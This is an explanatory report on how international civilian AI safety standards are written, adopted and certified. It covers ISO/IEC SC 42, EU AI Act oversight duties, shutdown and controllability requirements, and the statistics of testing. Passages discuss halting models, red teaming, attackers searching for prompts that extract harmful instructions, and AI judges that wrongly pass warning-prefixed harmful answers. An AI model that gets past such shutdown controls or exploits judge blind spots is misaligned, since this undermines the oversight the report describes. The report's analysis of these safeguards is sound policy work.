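# International safety standards for civilian AI: how they are written, adopted and enforced

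## What international AI safety standards are and who writes them

An international AI safety standard is a document in which experts from several countries set out what an AI system, or the organisation behind it, must do to count as acceptably safe. Similar standards exist for medical equipment, industrial robots and the control systems of nuclear power plants. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. This report covers standards for civilian AI, meaning AI developed or used for non-military purposes, including general-purpose models sold to the public and to businesses. Most of them date from after 2017, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created a joint committee on AI. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report from the University of Oxford's Future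 of Humanity Institute, did much to develop the argument for using standards to govern AI across borders.

### One requirement in four forms

Principles, standards, regulations and treaties often address the same issues. One requirement that appears in all four is that people must be able to stop an AI system that is going wrong.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has a set of AI principles that governments endorse without legal obligation. Under the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD lists this point among the key elements of a later revision of its principles. The principle does not specify how quickly these mechanisms must work or who may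 trigger them.

A standard has to be exact because engineers will build to it and testers will check the result. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The system must represent its internal state to the controller well enough for control to be possible, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions to move from one state to another. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, count as unsafe. A stop button that cuts the power to a self-driving car in the fast lane would therefore not be enough, because the car would stop somewhere dangerous. The document also covers the handover of control from machine to person, the cost of that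 handover, and methods for testing controllability. ISO/IEC sell the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs. It is a technical specification, which has a lower approval threshold than a full International Standard, and its introduction presents it mainly as guidance.

The EU AI Act, a regulation, makes the requirement a legal duty. According to the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must deliver a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Article 14 does not define a safe state, and a standard can fill that kind of gap. However, TS 8200 allows the controller to be a human or "another external agent", which includes software, while Article 14 concerns oversight by natural persons. A system could therefore satisfy TS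 8200 but fail to comply with the law.

In a treaty, states bind one another. The closest example comes from road traffic. Amendments to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that took effect on 23 March 2016 allowed automated driving technology if it conforms with United Nations vehicle regulations or the driver can override it or switch it off, International Diplomat reported in *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*. A later United Nations amendment, Article 34bis, treats the requirement that every vehicle have a driver as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use, provided that the system complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument on vehicles, and domestic law on their operation. Because the technical requirements are in separate documents, specialists can revise them without amending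 the treaty.

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. The developers that signed it promised to build in ways to halt any model they operate, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. This promise is broader than Article 14, which concerns systems in use. The first binding treaty on AI in general is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which had 21 signatories in June 2026. Signatories become parties only when they ratify it, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page records that the European Union did so on 15 May 2026.

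### What "civilian" includes and leaves out

Civilian AI includes systems used by police forces and border agencies, as well as those used in hospitals, banks, schools and factories. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but the law may relax that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This exception would be unnecessary if the Act didn't cover those uses.

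The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe convention excludes matters of national defence. Part of the reason is legal, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and a separate body of international law already covers the use of force. Secrecy is another reason. A safety standard works by letting outsiders examine a system and compare results, and few governments would allow that for a weapon. Leaving defence out also makes agreement easier to reach. Voluntary standards tend to be less strict about this boundary. The scope clause of TS 8200 covers all types of organisations, including government agencies, with no exception for defence ministries, so an army may use it.

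These exclusions depend on purpose, which is a workable test for a missile guidance system or a tool that screens job applicants. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can draft customer emails for one buyer and analyse intelligence for another. In the EU, a system sold for both kinds of purpose stays within the Act, and the provider must comply. Some of the most important safety measures apply before a model has any buyer. A shutdown mechanism that operates during training, as the signatories in Paris promised, protects against the same failure whoever eventually uses the model. Products on public sale also create security risks, and the Paris Declaration singles out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its signatories agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, so even a civilian standard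 for the most capable models will probably have a confidential part.

### The bodies

ISO and IEC are independent, non-governmental organisations. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that ISO's members are national standards bodies and IEC's are national committees, and calls the standards-setting process "complex and murky". The two organisations have run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, since 1987. Its output includes the JPEG image format and widely used standards for data security.

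The AI committee, SC 42, is a subcommittee of JTC 1. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), JTC 1 resolved to set it up at a meeting in Vladivostok, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. In late 2024 its working groups, which do the drafting, had convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. ISO lists many organisations in liaison with SC 42, including the European Commission, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and Consumers International. They can contribute to the work but cannot vote.

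National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and SAC in China, send the experts, cast the votes and adopt the finished text as a national standard. Sweden's SIS sells *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) with the label IDT, for "identical", and the AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200* entry records the same adoption in Canada. Companies in both countries can therefore follow a national standard with the same wording as the international one.

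The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The same report counts 48 participating members in SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards arm is best known for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Its working groups include industry experts, academics and policymakers. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) lists the P7000 series on ethics and transparency and a 2024 standard on explainable AI among the standards they have produced.

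CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, was formed in 2021 and, according to ITU, has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. Its main task is to write the standards that support the EU AI Act, and it can develop texts jointly with SC 42.

Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which are newer. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. They mainly test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, for instance in cyberattacks or biology. They also write guidelines and testing protocols, which can later feed into formal standards. In 2024, several of these institutes and their counterparts elsewhere formed an international network, now called the International Network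 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Whether such institutes should write standards themselves is disputed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays the argument that their expertise would let them work faster than ISO and IEC, although outsiders may see them as less legitimate. ISO and IEC fund themselves partly by selling their documents, whereas governments fund the institutes, which can release their work for free.

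### From standard to certificate to accreditation

ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify anyone. ISO/IEC 42001 is their management system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. A company that wants to prove it follows the standard puts the required processes in place, then hires a certification body, usually a private firm, whose auditors examine records and interview staff. If the auditors are satisfied, the certification body issues a certificate and returns for periodic checks.

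A certificate is only as reliable as the auditor is competent, so an accreditation body assesses the certification firm. Most countries have an accreditation body that the government recognises, and these bodies review each other's work so that a certificate from one country can be trusted in another. They also need a standard for assessing certification firms. In autumn 2022 SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in 2025. A proposal to certify countries would apply the same approach to governments.

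A certificate covers only what the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how a company runs its processes, but checking whether a particular model halts when an operator tells it to requires a test of the model. Many schemes also don't use an outside auditor. The company declares that it complies, and a regulator may act later if the declaration proves false.

### What a standard can do between countries

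The most modest job of standards is to supply a shared vocabulary. Even the word "control" has different meanings in related documents, which TS 8200 distinguishes. In the standard on AI risk management, it means an organisation's ability to restrict sources of risk, while the technical report on functional safety uses it both for reducing risk and for operating equipment. Two people could therefore agree that a system has adequate controls but mean different things. SC 42 has a terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and in 2023 the committee supported a request to make it free.

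A standard can also serve as a common reference for law and trade. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, compared the national rules that put OECD Principle 1.4 into practice and found that they differ in detail even between jurisdictions that impose the same requirement. An exporter may therefore have to repeat similar tests in each market. If the laws referred to the same standard, one set of tests could satisfy several of them. Shipping offers a precedent, since the main treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO product standards.

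The third job, and the most demanding, is to set a common floor for competitors. Cihon feared a race to the bottom, in which countries court the AI industry with incentives and do not strengthen oversight to match. Whether a standard can prevent this depends on the incentives of those who are supposed to follow it. He separated "network" standards, which become more useful to each follower as others join, from "enforced" standards, which ask a company to bear a cost for the benefit of others. A telephone maker gains by matching everyone else's telephones. A polluter gains by ignoring the pollution standard while its rivals comply, which is the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so someone outside has to reward compliance or punish its absence. Cihon crossed this distinction with a second one, between standards for products and standards for processes:

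| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wi-Fi protocols; shipping container dimensions | Quality management (ISO 9001); information security (ISO/IEC 27001) |
| Enforced | Sustainably sourced paper; CE marking in Europe | Environmental management (ISO 14001); functional safety of road vehicles (ISO 26262) |

Much of AI safety belongs in the bottom row. The environmental standard shows that enforced standards can spread. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Companies paid because a certificate improved their standing with regulators. But Cihon acknowledged that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expected standards to be only a partial solution for AI too. He also thought that incentives to follow standards weaken as an activity gets further from a market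 transaction. A customer can ask for a certificate before buying a product, but a laboratory's internal research practices have no buyer to ask for one. He therefore thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community. The shutdown promise for training and internal use covers this kind of practice, which helps explain why it was made in a political declaration.

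### From 2019 to the present

When Cihon wrote, ISO's work on AI was mostly about market efficiency and IEEE's about ethics, and the leading laboratories that worried about safety were absent from both. He urged these laboratories to learn how standardisation works and to take part. He also suggested that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, become a liaison to the committees, and it is now on SC 42's list of liaisons. A shorter piece published that July, *Using International Standards as an Agile Tool for Governance* (Cihon, 2019), described standards as a first step towards guardrails in both international and market competition.

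Standards bodies have struggled to be agile. SC 42 agreed to ballot the controllability project at its meeting of April and May 2021, and the resulting specification, TS 8200, appeared in April 2024. ChatGPT was released about halfway between those dates. Coordination between the standards bodies has improved. Cihon had set ITU aside because of its narrow remit in AI, but ITU joined ISO and IEC in holding the first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi in October 2024. A shared database of AI standards opened in 2025, with entries from all three and from IEEE.

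Governments now treat international AI safety standards as a major political issue. In Paris, signatories including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, supported by common technical standards. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The regulator's own count consists of 29 foundational standards, in areas such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

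## Deciding what a standard should cover

Before drafting a standard, a committee has to decide whether the standard will apply to organisations, AI models, finished products or particular uses. A standard for organisations might require a software company to make someone responsible for AI risk. One for models might require the developer to test whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a pathogen. A product standard might set a maximum error rate for software that reads X-rays, while a standard for using that software might require a radiologist to confirm each result.

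The committee also has to choose which stage of a system's life the standard should cover. ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, a policy brief for governments and national standards bodies, treats that life as running from conception through development and operation to retirement. A test just before sale can't prevent the theft of a model during development, or catch mistakes that begin when staff have grown used to the system and stop checking it. The brief also argues that AI risks depend on how technology, people and institutions interact, so tests of a model on its own will miss some risks.

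Standards writers can make both choices by starting from a specific harm and asking who could prevent it, and when. For example, only the developer can stop someone copying a model from its servers, and only a hospital can make sure that a nurse has time to question the software's advice. A standard that gives a duty to someone who lacks the means to carry it out will probably produce paperwork without preventing the harm.

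### What the existing standards require

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is the vocabulary standard. It imposes no duties, but other standards take their definitions from it, so they inherit its gaps. An amendment on generative AI was still in draft in June 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 22989-2* page records that a second part, on healthcare, was registered as a new project in August 2024, and it was at the same stage almost two years later.

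ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the management system standard, is the only standard described here written for certification. Its first three clauses contain the scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements. Those seven have the same outline as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows those standards can extend its existing system to cover AI.

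| Clause of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role, such as developer or user of AI, and who is affected; decide which activities the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk; plan how to assess and treat risks and how to assess effects on people and society; set objectives |
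| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documentation |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans; repeat the assessments at set intervals and after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and report to management |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and prevent them from recurring |

An annex lists 38 controls, or specific measures, on matters such as data, suppliers, record-keeping and information for users. The organisation chooses the controls it needs, compares its choice with the annex and explains in writing anything it leaves out.

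ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk, and organisations can use it to carry out the risk assessment in clause 6. It adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and follows the same process, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes stage by stage. A bank introducing a chatbot would first decide what the chatbot is for and how much risk is acceptable. Next it would list what could go wrong, such as bad advice about a mortgage, and estimate the likelihood and consequences of each event. It would then compare each risk with the level it had set as acceptable and act on any that exceeded it. Throughout, it would keep records, consult the people concerned and watch for changes.

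The definition of "risk" used in this process matters for safety. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This includes opportunities, and it covers a delayed product launch as well as an injured customer. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000 also counts accepting a risk, or transferring it to someone else, as treating it. A company could therefore treat a risk by buying insurance, which protects its finances but not its customers. A committee that wants to protect the public should start from the Guide 51 definition.

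ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessment, which examines how an AI system's intended and foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and society. An assessment of the bank's chatbot might examine what happens to customers who write poorly in the language the bank uses, even if they are too few to affect the bank's profits. The standard helps an organisation identify, evaluate and document such effects, but the organisation decides whether they are acceptable.

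The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment doing the right thing at the right moment, such as a factory press stopping when a hand comes near. The designer can use an AI camera to detect the hand, so that the worker's safety depends on the AI, or can have AI run the press while a conventional light barrier cuts the power. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), discusses both designs. The new series adds requirements in its first part, guidance in the second and worked examples in the third. Under ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the series would be published within three years and might later become a full International Standard. All three parts were committee drafts in June 2026. Functional safety engineering works best where designers can specify the dangerous event and the safe response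 in advance. They can do this for a press, but it is much harder for a model that answers questions on any subject.

### What SC 42 has published and plans

In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed 43 published SC 42 documents and 49 under development. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) put the published total at 32 in September 2024, and it was 40 a year later. The 2025 plan gave 61 active projects, more than the catalogue's 49, possibly because it included early work that the catalogue omits. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* page gives 45 published documents.

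The committee has covered fewer subjects than these totals suggest. Twelve of the 43 published documents deal with data quality or big data, and eight of the 49 in development amend or revise existing texts. Several of the new projects would help a safety regulator, including a standard on logging, which was close to publication, and one on what an incident report should contain.

### Gaps for frontier models

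Ziosi and colleagues found that the existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 date from 2023, and their drafters did most of the work before general-purpose models came into wide use. Risk management normally begins with a product's intended use, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer hasn't thought of.

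The table compares six safety issues for frontier models with the SC 42 catalogue of June 2026. The comparison relies on titles, so a general document may touch on an issue that its title doesn't name.

| Issue | Nearest SC 42 work | What a standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Red teaming (TS 42119-7), newly registered; risks of generative AI (TS 25568), committee draft | Which capabilities to test for, and which results should stop a release |
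| Security of model weights | None by title | Which attackers the developer must be able to keep out |
| Agents' permissions | None by title | What an agent may do without a person's approval |
| Shutdown | Controllability (TS 8200), published; human oversight (42105), final draft | How to halt a model in training, or many copies at once |
| Internal use before release | None by title | Which checks must come before staff use the model |
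| Open-weight release | None by title | Which checks must come before a step that the developer cannot reverse |

Shutdown has the best coverage. For dangerous capabilities, work has begun on methods, but there is no visible work on limits. Singapore put forward another document on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, when it hosted SC 42's meeting in April 2026. Indiplomacy (2026) described the document as focused on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). According to its catalogue title, it covers only systems that take text prompts and return text, which leaves out much of what an agent does.

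An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or running programs. In SC 42's 2025 plan, agents appear only in the roadmaps. One working group planned to look at data management for agents within a year, and another planned to identify possible projects on agents within three years. A list of proposals that ISO (2026) circulated in August includes a governance framework for "agent trustworthiness" from the blockchain committee. If that project goes ahead, the first ISO rules on agents may appear in a standard about distributed ledgers.

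Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A standard on protecting weights may belong with SC 27, a sister committee of SC 42 that handles information security. SC 27's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 27001, already covers weights as one kind of valuable information, but it lets each company judge how much protection is enough. ISO/IEC 42001 can cover a laboratory's internal use of its own models, but it does not specify which tests the laboratory must run before that use.

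Companies' own frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that describe what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous, are more specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. As a model approaches a threshold, the developer commits to stronger security for the model's weights and stronger safeguards on its use. Some of these rules would make a good starting point for a standard. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that Anthropic's security rules for one tier of models define which attackers they do and do not cover. An auditor could check a company's defences against such a list.

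But the frameworks differ widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against a set of risk management criteria, and the median company got 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%, so a standard that only required existing best practice would raise the quality of frameworks considerably. The best scores were highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. One explanation in the study is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing frontier risks are still being developed.

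This difference affects whether ISO and IEC should try to fill the gaps at all. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. They concluded that the traditional bodies should stick to well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and form partnerships with faster institutions for "leading-edge" technical specifications. Their case study covered bias in language models, so it is weaker evidence on weight security, where engineers have decades of experience protecting secrets to draw on. ISO and IEC could reasonably start with security, responsibilities and shutdown procedures, while AI safety institutes develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, which will need frequent revision.

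### A worked example: hospital triage

Suppose a software firm sells an AI assistant to hospital emergency departments. Arriving patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant ranks the patients by urgency for a nurse. The firm pays a large developer for access to a general-purpose model over the internet and adds its own instructions, medical guidelines and screens.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) uses terms from EU law. In these terms, the hospital is the deployer, the software firm is the downstream provider and the developer is the model provider. Each can follow different standards.

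The hospital can manage its use of AI under ISO/IEC 42001 and assess the effects on patients with ISO/IEC 42005. The coming guidance on human oversight could help the hospital plan the nurse's role. SC 42 and ISO's health informatics committee also plan a document on whether a clinic is ready to adopt AI.

The software firm has the most specific standards to work from. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the firm can use ISO 14971, which sets out how manufacturers identify hazards to patients, reduce them and monitor them after the sale. ITU's 2025 report also lists a 2024 ITU standard on assessing the quality of AI-based medical software. If the assistant does not count as a medical device, the firm has less to rely on, and a risk framework for other healthcare AI software is only at the planning stage.

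ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 cover the developer's organisation and its handling of risk, but neither sets a performance requirement for the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, developers that sign it must keep the model's documentation up to date and supply information to downstream firms within 14 days of a request. They must also assess systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. An error in ranking chest pain would probably not count as a systemic risk.

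Now suppose the developer replaces the model with a new version that gives better answers on average but is slightly more reassuring when patients describe a heart attack in unusual terms. The developer has no reason to test for this, since triage is one of thousands of uses. The software firm tested only the old version. The hospital's screen looks the same as before, and the nurse, who has come to trust the rankings, lets one of these patients wait. All three organisations may have followed the standards that apply to them.

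The missing requirement is for the developer to give the software firm advance notice of a change, continued access to the old version while the firm repeats its tests, and a way to switch back. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers and customers but leaves terms like these to the contract, and a small firm has little influence over a large developer. A standard could fix this by requiring a minimum notice period from anyone who supplies models for safety-related products.

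If the model's weights were open, the software firm could keep its own copy, and no one could replace the model without the firm's knowledge. But the developer could not recall a faulty version. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act also exempts developers of open-source models from some duties, including documentation for downstream firms, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### One standard for every sector, or many

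SC 42 writes horizontal standards, which apply in every sector. Slides by its chair, Wael Diab, show specialist committees building their own standards on top of these. ISO lists railways, nuclear instruments, robotics, dentistry and lifts among the committees in liaison with SC 42, and any of these might do so.

The main advantage of a horizontal standard is consistency. A company that sells to banks and hospitals can use one set of definitions and one management system, and small firms have fewer documents to buy. A horizontal standard can also apply to developers of general-purpose models, who do not belong to any one sector. Its weakness is that it cannot set one acceptable level of risk for every use. One wrong answer in a hundred may be tolerable for film recommendations but not for drug doses, so a standard that covers both has to let its users set the limit.

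Sector committees can set that limit because they know the hazards and often have accident records and a regulator to consult. But they may duplicate one another's work or define the same term differently. Their standards also tend to apply only to the maker of the finished product, as in the triage example, where the medical standards did not cover the model developer.

ISO is producing both kinds. Its August 2026 list includes proposals on AI in space systems and in tourism data, and ISO (2026) listed a proposal in February for definitions and concepts on AI safety in road vehicles. The uncrewed aircraft committee is instead preparing a report on how to apply existing AI standards to drones, which should show where those standards fall short before anyone drafts new ones.

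It is probably best to divide the work by what each committee knows. Horizontal standards should contain the definitions, the risk process and the duties of companies that supply one another. Sector standards should set the acceptable error rates and the tests, and binding rules for cars or medical devices can then refer to those standards. Frontier models also need their own standard, because dangers such as help with a cyberattack come from the model itself and are similar across sectors.

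### Why a certified company can sell an unsafe product

The firm that makes the triage assistant could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its product misses heart attacks. One reason is that the firm decides which activities its management system covers. A certificate for its billing software would not apply to the triage assistant, but a customer who sees only the logo may not realise this.

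Even if the certificate covers the assistant, the firm sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose it decides that the assistant may underrate 3% of emergencies. The auditors will check that managers approved this figure, that staff measured the actual rate and that someone acted when it rose. The standard sets no maximum, so a firm that chose 0.3% can receive the same certificate. Auditors also look at a sample of records on particular days, and the model may change before their next visit.

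The certificate still has some value, because a firm that measures its errors and makes someone responsible for them is more likely to notice a problem than one that does neither. Management systems also cover activities that a product test can't, such as how a company handles complaints. But a hospital choosing between two AI assistants needs evidence about the assistants themselves, which the certificate doesn't provide.

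Standards bodies are working to link company processes to product requirements. EN 18286, a European quality management standard, does this for the product requirements of the EU AI Act. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 approved a joint group with ISO's conformity assessment committee to write a framework for schemes that assess AI systems (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The framework, ISO/IEC 42007, had reached the draft International Standard stage by June 2026. It will help organisations design certification schemes for products. To certify the triage assistant, such a scheme would still need a limit on missed emergencies and an agreed way to measure them.

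## Writing requirements that can be tested

A hospital might require a triage assistant to "reliably recognise emergencies". Two laboratories could test the same assistant against that requirement and reach opposite conclusions, because each would have to decide what counts as an emergency, which patients to test with and how many mistakes "reliably" allows. A testable requirement specifies these points before testing begins. The following clause for the assistant is invented, and its 1% limit is only an illustration.

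| Element | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Property | The assistant must not rank an emergency patient as able to wait. A case is an emergency if two doctors, working separately, say it needs immediate treatment; a third doctor decides if they differ |
| Conditions | The version on sale, with its normal settings, on a random sample of past arrivals at hospitals that had no part in its development; a separate test for each language the product supports |
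| Measure | Emergencies ranked as able to wait, divided by all emergencies in the test; a crash or missing answer counts as a miss |
| Threshold | Below 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Sample size | 299 emergencies with no miss, or 473 with at most one; the laboratory chooses before it starts |
| Record | Model version, settings, test code, every case and output, and the reason for leaving out any case |

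Small changes of wording can ruin such a clause. Suppose one arrival in ten is an emergency and the clause defines the error rate as missed emergencies divided by all patients. An assistant that missed one emergency in ten would have an error rate of only 1%. Dividing by emergencies alone fixes this but makes the test more expensive, since the laboratory needs the records of about 3,000 arrivals to find 299 emergencies.

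### Process and performance requirements

The triage clause is a performance requirement. It limits how often the product fails, and the firm decides how to stay within the limit. A process requirement prescribes what the firm does, for example "have a procedure for testing new versions". ISO/IEC 42001 consists mostly of process requirements.

Performance requirements relate more directly to the harm they are meant to prevent. A hospital can use the results to compare two products, and a firm that finds a cheaper way to reduce errors is free to use it. But they only work for failures that someone can count. Nobody can measure the security of a model's weights by counting thefts, because even one would be a disaster. Very rare failures are also hard to measure. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure, which is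 impossible if a doctor has to review each one.

Process requirements can cover these cases and can apply before anyone has developed a good test. They also deal better with change, since only a process requirement obliges someone to test again when a developer replaces the model behind the triage assistant. But meeting them, like holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, doesn't guarantee a safe product.

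Many standards will need both performance limits and process requirements. A clause could say that the firm must repeat the emergency test before releasing each new version and must withhold any version that fails. An auditor can compare the date of the test with the date of release. In general, committees should set performance limits where failures can be counted, and should write process requirements so that following them leaves a dated record.

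### How many trials are enough

If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 299 trials, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A system that fails 1% of the time or more therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what "95% confidence" means here. With 298 trials, the chance would be slightly above 5%.

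A test can also allow one failure. The probability of at most one failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which drops below 5% at 473 trials when *p* is 1%. The last column below gives the chance that a system passes if its true failure rate is a tenth of the limit.

| Limit on failure rate | Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a very good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
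| 1% | 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 1% | 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 74% |

A test that allows no failures still rejects a product about a quarter of the time when the product's failure rate is one-tenth of the limit. The longer test costs more but rejects fewer good products. Dividing three by the limit gives a quick estimate of the length of the shortest test.

The laboratory has to choose its test in advance. If it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The chance rises to 22% if a firm may try the 299-trial test five times and submit the best result. The record should therefore include abandoned and failed tests.

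Trials are often less independent than they look. A tester might write 30 scenarios and ten versions of each, making 300 trials. If the versions of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the test is only as informative as 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of separate scenarios as well as a minimum number of prompts.

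This calculation doesn't apply to adversarial users, because they don't choose their prompts at random. If a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison in response to one prompt in 10,000, a test with 299 random prompts would probably miss the problem. But an attacker can keep searching until a prompt works, then reuse and publish it, so the failure rate that matters is the rate for that one prompt. For this kind of risk, a clause can instead specify how many skilled testers must attack the system, for how many hours, and with which tools and what knowledge of the system. If ten specialists fail to break the chatbot in a week, that is useful evidence, but it does not give a probability that an eleventh would also fail.

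### What happened when several institutes ran the same tests

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises, run mainly to compare testing methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 study of evaluation infrastructure, found none published since, so the best evidence on whether official testers agree is more than a year old.

| | November 2024 | February 2025, multilingual part | July 2025 |
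|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain | The same nine |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two for cyberattacks |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| Task | Answer questions | Respond safely to harmful requests | Act safely as an agent; solve hacking puzzles |

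The 2024 exercise produced the clearest case of testers getting different results from the same model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

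On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 when tested by the British team, 77.5 by Singapore's and 82.7 by the American team. The teams had deliberately used different prompts. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two. A standard therefore has to specify how hard testers should try to get the model to perform well. To test everyday reliability, they should use the kind of prompts that customers write. To test for dangerous capabilities, they should make a serious effort to draw those capabilities out, because a criminal would do the same.

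The 2025 exercises also raised the problem of who marks the answers. People take a long time to read thousands of responses, so testers often use a second AI model to judge them. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with human markers. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The AI judge often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

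The Japanese results show how this could change whether a model passes. In one set of 400 responses from a single model, people marked 30 as unacceptable, but the judge flagged only 11 of those. The failure rate was 7.5% by human marking and under 3% by the judge's, so with a 5% limit the model would fail by the first measure and pass by the second. The true gap may be larger, because the markers could see the judge's ratings and may have been swayed by them.

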